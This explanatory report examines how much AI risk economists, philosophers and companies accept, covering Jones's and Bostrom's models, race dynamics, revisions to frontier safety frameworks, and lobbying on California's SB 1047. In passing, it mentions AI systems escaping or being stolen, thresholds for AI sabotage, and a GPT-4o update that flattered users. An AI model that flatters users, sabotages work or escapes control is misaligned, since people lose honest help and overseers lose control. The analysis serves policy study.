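In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it. Each person's consumption is multiplied by exp(gT), where g is the growth rate, and humanity survives with probability exp(−dT), where d is the yearly risk of extinction. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever.

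Let u(c) be the well-being a person gets from consuming an amount c, with death counting as zero. Society wants to make exp(−dT) × u(c) as large as possible. Running the AI slightly longer has a cost and a benefit:

- The cost is the extra chance of losing everything, d × u(c).
- The benefit is the extra consumption, gc, times the well-being that one more unit of consumption brings, u′(c).

Society should stop when the two are equal, which means when

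u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies usually value a life at about $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. This value rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

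Jones tried a growth rate of 10% and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, and said his risk figures were "completely made up". With these numbers g/d is 10, so society should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off:

- **Logarithmic utility.** Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times higher. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33%.
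- **Risk aversion of 2.** Well-being is 7 − 1/c, so extra consumption soon adds very little. A year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher. That takes 4.5 years, and the total risk is 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/d is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never turn the AI on, whichever kind of utility people have. The cut-off is a yearly risk of about 1.7%, and nobody can estimate AI's risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

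This first model also assumes that the economy would not grow without AI, which overstates AI's benefits. Houlden (2024), in an extension also called *'The AI Dilemma'*, added 2% ordinary annual growth and spread the risk over time. With almost logarithmic utility, the best length of time to run AI fell from 37 years to 15.

### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

In Jones's model, a person with a risk aversion of 2 has a well-being of 6 today, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. That person should therefore accept at most a one-in-seven (about 14%) chance of extinction, however large the gain in consumption. When Jones allowed for the growth that would happen anyway, the limit fell to 7%.

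In a second model, Jones supposed that AI would raise growth to 10% a year and also cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable one-time risk of extinction rose from 5% to 29%, because a longer life adds whole years of well-being instead of slightly improving each one.

Most of that increase comes from the longer life. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, so a life with a 1% death rate is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years at today's level of well-being. With a 0.5% death rate it is worth about 67. A person could accept a 25% chance of death to move from 50 to 67 without losing on average. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both concern how long people live, so promises of cures justify much more risk than promises of growth.

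### Bostrom's surgery comparison

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone else will eventually die too unless medicine changes radically. His argument surprised many people who knew his work, because he is a philosopher who helped make extinction from AI a serious academic subject.

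Suppose people have an average of 40 years left to live. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would stop ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, launching it raises average life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

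The same formula gives very different answers for smaller promises:

| What success brings | Years left after success | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Four extra years | 44 | 9% |
| Twenty extra years | 60 | 33% |
| A 150-year lifespan, for someone aged 30 | 120 | 67% |
| An end to ageing | 1,400 | 97% |

Someone who expects the largest benefit in these rows can accept a risk ten times higher than someone who expects four more years, even if they agree completely about how dangerous AI is. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections. But no treatment has yet stopped human ageing, so the figure is a guess about a technology that doesn't exist.

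The formula also ranks a 3% chance of 1,400 years of life slightly above a certain 40 years, though most people would disagree. Bostrom acknowledges that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and his later calculations include a mild aversion to such gambles.

### When to launch

Bostrom's break-even formula compares launching immediately with never launching. His next model adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. He assumes that people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch and a 1 in 1,400 chance after a successful one. He also assumes that the risk of the launch killing everyone falls by a fixed percentage each year.

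Waiting another year makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk is already lower than this, waiting only costs lives. The formula gives these waiting times:

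| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

When safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk so little that the best choice is often to launch immediately, even with a 50% chance of killing everyone. When safety improves very quickly, a wait of a few years is enough. In Bostrom's adjusted versions of the model, caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, and so does an aversion to gambles. Expecting a better quality of life after superintelligence shortens it.

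In a more detailed version, the pace of safety work varies. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after a company has built AGI but before it has released it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fairly rapid progress, and then a slowdown. The best pause at that stage usually lasts between a few months and a few years. In some scenarios it is also best to reach AGI sooner, to start this period earlier. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly but take their time before releasing it widely.

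Bostrom also added safety tests, which a dangerous system is more likely to fail. Developers should then launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He notes that the tests are useful only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

The model's weak point is its treatment of the pause. It assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch, but a system might escape or be stolen while researchers are still studying it. A company with close rivals may also be unable to wait. Bostrom thinks a pause is safest when the leading developer uses up its own lead, but he says that lead is currently a few months at most. Developers can easily follow the first half of his advice and then find that competition prevents them from pausing.

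### What a year of delay costs

The break-even risk of 97% is irrelevant if superintelligence would still be available later. Bostrom acknowledges that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose call for a global ban he criticizes, seem to want superintelligence eventually.

Bostrom's timing model rightly compares launching now with launching later, but it overstates how many people would die during a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The model uses 2.5% because it gives everyone the same chance of dying every year, when most deaths come in old age. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months with Bostrom's death rate and about ten years with the real one.

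The size of the expected benefit matters just as much. If success would give people 60 years of life instead of 1,400, the best wait in the same example is nearly 11 years, even with Bostrom's death rate.

As a rough rule based on the real death rate, a one-year delay is worth it for people alive today if it lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That holds even if superintelligence would have prevented all 62 million deaths that year. Early in a dangerous project, a year of safety work might easily reduce the risk that much. But once the risk is down to 2%, another year is unlikely to halve it, and waiting probably leads to more deaths than it prevents.

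The surgery comparison has a similar problem. Bostrom's heart patient has months to live, while the average person has decades and can wait for a better surgeon or another treatment. Bostrom accepts that it might make sense to wait 50 years if weaker AI or ordinary medicine were about to slow ageing by 90%.

Delay also postpones ordinary economic gains. Houlden considered a six-month pause in a scenario where AI would raise growth to 30% a year but carry a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If the pause cut that yearly risk by a tenth or less, it usually did slightly more harm than good. It helped only if people kept benefiting from extra wealth and either they discounted the future little or the pause cut the risk by the full tenth. Houlden later found that a mistake in the code for choosing the best pause length had hidden some cases where pausing was worthwhile.

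### People outside the calculation

Bostrom explicitly counts only people who are alive now and leaves future generations for later work. This is a large omission, because extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, while a ten-year delay would do them almost no harm. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

Even a modest concern for the future changes his results. Suppose people valued humanity's survival as much as another 1,400 years of their own lives, whether or not they lived to see it. In the example with a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait would rise from eight months to about seven years.

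Jones's model seems to imply the opposite. If AI doubles life expectancy, giving more weight to the future can make a risk of over 90% acceptable, because future people would also live longer. But this assumes that refusing AI now means losing those longer lives forever. If society could still gain them 20 years later, future generations would have no reason to accept such a risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects most strongly to the absence of consent, since nobody could refuse the launch of a superintelligence the way a patient can refuse surgery. He wants consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" rather than unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban. He also suspects that most people would reject a 1,000-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of apocalypse, though he cites no survey.

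A majority vote would not fully solve the problem, since those who voted against it would still face the danger. Stopping AI would also affect people who haven't agreed to it, including dying patients who would accept almost any risk. But Starr's finding that people accept far less risk when they have not chosen it suggests that Bostrom's formula overstates what the public would tolerate.

People also have very different interests in the timing of a launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's formula puts the best launch time at once for someone who expects to live five more years, and 14 years away for someone who expects to live 70. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to the worst-off should launch sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose.

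That argument depends on those people receiving the treatment. The model gives every survivor the same long life, but someone who could never afford the treatment would take the risk without any chance of benefiting. Bostrom's paper largely leaves out the question of who would gain most. It also allows readers to treat the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to certain death for 97% of people and very long lives for the rest. Most people would surely consider a policy with the second outcome monstrous.

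Bostrom considers people's love for their families but thinks the effects roughly cancel out. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents. He has told critics that he wouldn't endorse the focus on existing people as a complete moral view. He thinks it may be one part of a better view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile. He also points out that governments do far more for living citizens than for future ones.

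He says that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy". For example, a badly run pause could drive research into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Häggström considers these disclaimers too convenient and fears that policymakers will take the conclusions literally. The concern is reasonable, because the surgery comparison is easier to remember than the assumptions behind it.

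### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Bostrom and Jones both find that larger benefits justify more risk. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about speed. In their model, each sector of the economy decides when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to return to the old one.

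Society can learn how likely a disaster is by waiting. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. So it makes sense to adopt AI first in the sectors where the harm would be smallest, and to speed up adoption as a disaster looks less likely.

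Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Faster growth therefore makes a disaster worse, but it also makes the distant future so rich that a short delay matters less. The economy should take about 40 years to fully adopt a new technology that grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

The result holds only when the damage from a disaster is larger than what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. The model requires growth to stay below 4% a year, so it can't represent the 10–20% growth that Amodei describes. It also assumes that people learn about the danger equally quickly whether or not they use the technology, whereas the RAND model of self-driving cars assumed that driving makes the cars safer. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that some experimentation would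 be worthwhile if people learn from early use how to avoid harm.

They also find that private companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a disaster looks unlikely.

### Spending on safety

A society that decides to accept some risk from AI should still pay to reduce it. Jones (2025) estimated how much in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per capita.

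In his main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for the decade. If people also value one future generation as large as the present population, the figure rises to 29.5%.

Because these inputs are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. Spending at least 1%, which for the United States would be nearly $300 billion a year, was justified in about 65% of the runs. But in a third of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. How well safety spending works is probably the hardest input to estimate, and nobody has tested it at anything like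 this scale.

His main estimate gives no weight to future generations, which makes it useful for governments. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a democratic government can't act on an argument based on the distant future, which would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do.

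### What competition does to safety

All of these calculations except the one about private companies assume that someone is choosing on behalf of society. In practice, several developers decide separately. Bostrom and two colleagues studied this situation more than a decade earlier. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. The race works like this:

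1. Each team has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its skill minus its safety.
3. The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.6, there is a 60% chance that its AI works and a 40% chance of disaster.
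4. Each team also has a level of enmity towards the others. At 0 it doesn't care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When teams know neither their own skill nor anyone else's, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum skill divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1. If maximum skill and enmity are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity were 0.5 instead, two teams would both take full precautions.

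Knowing more about each other can make the teams less careful. If the two bitter rivals can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader takes less care over safety when the other team is close behind. But sharing information can also build trust, and less hostility between the teams lowers the risk.

The model is simple. Teams choose their precautions only once, and no government can inspect them. But it helps separate the effect of rivalry from the effect of large expected benefits, because the size of the benefit does not appear in the formula. Doubling the value of a successful AI to everyone would not make any team less careful. The teams cut corners because each would rather win than let a rival win. Profits or military power that went mainly to the winner would give them a reason to cut corners, but a cure for cancer that reached everyone,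 whichever company found it, would not.

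## AI companies' rules for testing, release and stopping

Leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do when a model has them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a framework, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia. AI companies don't publish a formula for how much risk they will accept, but they write these frameworks themselves and can change them, so the revisions are some of the best evidence of what they are willing to tolerate.

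### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. The rules on biological weapons work like this:

1. OpenAI describes a danger. For example, a model might help someone with only basic training to make a known biological weapon.
2. It tests how much the model would add to the tools that such a person already had in 2021.
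3. It compares the result with two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if its help would be meaningful. It reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert create a highly dangerous new pathogen, or could run the whole process of making a biological threat without people.
4. The threshold determines the response. At High, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and add safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out which safeguards would be good enough.

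A model can become dangerous partway through training, so a company has to test early. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test its models each time their effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold. It also aimed to set its warning tests to trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If the danger began at 60 units of effective compute, the tests would trigger at 10. A model that didn't trigger them at 9 units would be tested again at 36, still well short of 60.

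This scheme needs clear test results, but Anthropic's results have become less clear as its models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing them didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies ended, stronger models were available.

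Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most tests of whether AI could automate research that they could no longer measure its limits. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. They knew the model well, but their employer wanted to sell it. When results are unclear, hopes about the benefits or pressure to release can also more easily influence the decision.

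### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It said it would manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. To avoid a "race to the bottom", it added in a footnote that the danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous. It allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state whose reckless development was about to cause a global catastrophe.

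Anthropic already expected large benefits from AI when it promised to stop if necessary. Its policy opened with a prediction that AI would create "major economic and social value".

The next few revisions kept the promise but loosened some of the details. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold margin and allowed up to six months between some tests instead of three, because testing so often had left too little time to test thoroughly. In May 2025, the month it first turned on its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that misuse was more likely to come from users who got around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

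Anthropic gave up the general promise on February 24, 2026. In version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up AI research:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead.
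- If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. In April 2026 it clarified that it might pause in other cases too. By July, the wording in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was that it "would strongly consider" doing so. This statement of intent is much weaker than the 2023 promise.

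Anthropic said it made the change because its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act, and because American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone, citing a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". It argued that if a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition".

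Some of this is persuasive. Anthropic could have kept the promise on paper by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, and admitting the problem was more honest. But it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at a reasonable cost. So it abandoned the promise before the promise had become very expensive to keep.

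The argument also depends on how much good Anthropic does by staying at the frontier of AI development. A pause would not make its rivals' models more dangerous, so the world would lose only what Anthropic contributes there, such as safety research and influence over policy.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a matter of trust and asked how far the company had broken its word. Holden Karnofsky, who had advocated the change inside Anthropic, replied that specific commitments had been a mistake and that public goals would work better. He had not been at the company when it made those commitments.

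In exchange, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Some reports require outside review, and since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request such a review. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power for the August 2026 report.

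### What happens when a rival is less careful

OpenAI had already made its rules depend partly on its rivals. Its first framework, from December 2023, let it release a model only if the risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The April 2025 version instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves more to the company's judgement. OpenAI also added a provision that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protection.

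OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the provision, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on threats to human survival. They also complained that OpenAI had made testing for political disinformation voluntary.

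Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. Some changes made it stricter, such as the lower thresholds added in April 2026 to catch significant dangers earlier (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). But when the company decides whether it can release a model that might help people cause harm, it can consider what is already available. It reasons that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if other public models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations".

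This reasoning is sound for a single decision. If anyone can already download a model that explains how to attack a power station, blocking the same answer in one company's product does little. But suppose three companies have equally capable models, and each is considering dropping an expensive safeguard. Each can correctly say that dropping its own would add little risk if the other two had already dropped theirs. Once all three have dropped the safeguard, criminals can use any of the models, and no company thinks it caused the problem.

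OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a careless rival slows the decline in standards but doesn't stop it, because a company can lower its own and still be better than the worst one. Anthropic instead requires both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals.

Google DeepMind's framework is also unusually direct about trading safety for benefits. The company normally requires adequate protection against theft before it accepts the risk of a model that has reached one of the framework's thresholds. But it can accept weaker protection if it decides that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and nobody can recall them once people have downloaded them. The clause only permits this trade, so it is weaker evidence of risk tolerance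 than an actual release would be. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the revision an improvement overall but found that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

### Testing times and resignations at OpenAI

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a May launch date its leaders had already chosen. Staff received invitations to a launch party before testing began. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

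OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, which suggests but does not prove that rivalry influenced the date. OpenAI's tests rated the model no higher than medium risk, so the release did not break the company's rules. OpenAI later wrote that until 2025 its models' limitations had made it confident that they were safe to release. If that was right, hurrying the tests probably did little harm, but doing the same with a stronger model would be much more dangerous.

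In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to test new models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week for the o3 model. People familiar with the work blamed competition, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made it more efficient. The Decoder noted that OpenAI published its revised framework shortly after these reports. OpenAI justified the revision partly by saying that "more frequent deployments require scalable evaluations". In this case the company was adapting its tests to its release schedule, although automated tests can be as good as slow ones.

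Later that month OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with them too readily. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in a trial liked the new version, so the company went ahead. It withdrew the update within days and called the release a mistake. OpenAI had evidence that customers liked the product, so it could make this choice without expecting AI to bring abundance.

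Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in the week it launched GPT-4o, in the best-known protest over the company's priorities. They had led a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team.

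Leike's complaint was about products, which suggests that OpenAI was motivated more by revenue than by hopes of curing disease. It is also one side of an internal dispute, and Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI safely. Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so he evidently still thought that a company should be building such models. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had resigned in April because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

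### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organizations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It added that it would have to speed up its safety work to keep risks low.

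Here the expected benefit was a reason for caution. The model could make software safer, but only if defenders could use it before attackers had anything similar. A general release would have brought in more customers but lost much of the defenders' head start.

The danger was real, though the restriction may also have helped the company's business by advertising how capable the model was. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Such a lead also makes it easier for a company to delay release.

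The four thresholds in version 3.0 of Anthropic's written policy cover two levels of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not hacking. The company was therefore more careful than the thresholds required, but they would not prevent it from making the opposite choice next time. In June, about two months after announcing the restriction, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders a head start and was too short to have postponed many cures.

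### How developers rank risks

Frameworks and famous resignations reveal little about the choices that ordinary developers make. In June 2026, Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, reported interviews with 35 developers at IBM who were building AI agents, systems that use tools and act on a user's behalf. Each developer ranked five risks relevant to their own product and explained the order. The most common reasons for taking a risk seriously were:

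| Reason | Developers who gave it |
|---|---|
| The agent would do its job badly | 14 |
| People would not trust or use it | 13 |
| It could fail badly once in service | 12 |
| It could break the law or other rules | 11 |
| Clients or current business plans made it important | 9 |

Developers paid less attention to harms further from the product, such as job losses. One developer put off dealing with the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". Lee and colleagues concluded that developers usually met more obstacles than encouragement when they tried to reduce a risk they couldn't connect to business success.

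The burden of safeguards was one such obstacle. Twenty-two developers said that controls took a lot of engineering work, and 12 said that the controls made agents perform worse. An agent's ability to act without asking makes it both useful and dangerous, so a developer who limits its tools usually gives up some of the benefit too. By contrast, Uber's test cars drove just as well when the company put a second person in them.

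Expectations affected some teams more directly. Eight developers said they had to work out what agents could really do before they could tell which risks were worth addressing. Hype made the dangers harder for those teams to see, whether or not anyone had decided that the benefits justified them.

IBM does not build frontier models, and 35 people at one company can't represent the whole industry. The interviews covered failures such as leaked data and deleted files, not human extinction. All the participants had worked on reducing risks in some way, so their colleagues may pay even less attention to risks. The finding about legal rules is still useful, because these developers acted on dangers to the product, and a fine can make a danger to other people a danger to the product as well.

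### Benefits, rivals and revenue

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes the clearest appeal to benefits of any company safety document. Anthropic concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". It mentioned the vast benefits of AI, but most of the section describes the good that Anthropic can do by remaining a leading company. It can develop safety methods that others copy, advise governments, study its own models' faults, and help scientists and charities use AI. For example, more than 10,000 scientists had used its research connectors in the previous 28 days.

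Anthropic did not quantify the risks or the benefits it compared. It rated three of its four main risks as very low and the fourth as low but very uncertain, so the benefits did not have much to outweigh. It also acknowledged that it might be helping other developers build dangerous systems faster. Anthropic wrote that the argument from benefits might become "more load-bearing" if risks rose. The report therefore shows how a company could use expected benefits to justify a serious risk, but Anthropic had not yet needed to do so.

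In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access. The filters were still off when Anthropic published its February report, which described the risk of known chemical and biological weapons as very low. The lapse looks more like poor oversight than a result of competition or the promise of cures.

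Rivalry explains the changes to the written rules better than expected benefits do. Anthropic expected AI to be enormously valuable both in 2023, when it refused to treat other companies' models as an excuse, and in 2026, when it made its promises depend on those models. Anthropic says the main changes between those years were in the competition, the political climate and the difficulty of the safeguards. OpenAI's 2025 provision also depends on what a rival does, and a larger expected benefit would not trigger it. This fits the race model, in which the value of AI to everyone has no effect on how careful each team is.

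The comparison is confounded because Anthropic's revenue also grew enormously between 2023 and 2026, which made a pause far more expensive. The company's hopes for AI may also have grown. Amodei's 2024 prediction that AI would defeat most diseases was much more specific than the "value" mentioned in the 2023 policy.

Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier makes benefits, competition and revenue inseparable. Its leading position depends on paying customers and new models, so it could justify almost any profitable release as protecting its ability to help the public. Anthropic wrote that it did not see its position as "something to be preserved at all costs", but did not say what level of risk would make it give up that position.

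## Bargaining over AI law in the United States and Europe

An AI company can rewrite its own safety framework when a rival catches up, but only legislators can change a law. Companies that think a bill goes too far have to persuade them, usually by describing what the public would lose if it passed. Comparing the companies' written arguments with what legislators did next is a fairly good way to see whether promised benefits affect the rules.

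### SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. Congress had passed no similar law, so the bill would have set a national standard in practice, according to Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. The final version covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

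- write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm
- be able to shut down the models they controlled
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours

OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. It also argued that national security was a federal matter, and that federal rules would help the United States stay ahead of China. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned of lost investment and jobs. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, more than 140 companies signed a letter from the startup funder Y Combinator criticizing the bill.

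Business lobbyists cited the largest economic estimate. In *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the Chamber called AI "foundational to America's economic growth" and cited a McKinsey estimate that generative AI would contribute $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. It did not mention that this estimate was for the whole world. Nor did it estimate how much of this growth SB 1047 would prevent, which a governor would need to know to judge the bill. The loss would have been $26 billion to $44 billion a year if the bill had reduced the worldwide benefit by 1%, but negligible if its only cost had been a few safety engineers' salaries.

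Neither OpenAI nor the Chamber mentioned curing diseases. OpenAI modestly compared AI to "the telephone or the internet", though a month later its chief executive made much larger claims for AI in *The Intelligence Age*. Joly noticed that promoters of earlier technologies had also played down to regulators how new those technologies were.

Wiener replied that leaving California would not help anyone, since the bill applied to every company that did business there. Wiener (2024), *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, complained about what the two firms had been telling startup founders. Hardly any startup spent $100 million training a model, so the warnings about startups' own compliance costs were weaker than the argument about open models. Many startups built products on these models, whose weights anyone can download, and a large developer that feared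 lawsuits might stop releasing them. A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute predicted a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier.

Anthropic, the company that warned most about catastrophe, still asked for a weaker law. It first offered to support the bill if Wiener made changes, including removing "broad pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to punish a company before anything had gone wrong. Wiener narrowed that power in August. According to Bustamante, he also dropped a planned state agency and the penalty for perjury. Anthropic (2024) then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Punishing a company afterwards is a poor remedy for a disaster when the damage exceeds the company's worth, which is why Congress had to arrange compensation for reactor accidents through the Price-Anderson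 Act.

Members of Congress from California acknowledged the changes but still objected, citing "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Both houses of the state legislature passed the bill by large majorities anyway.

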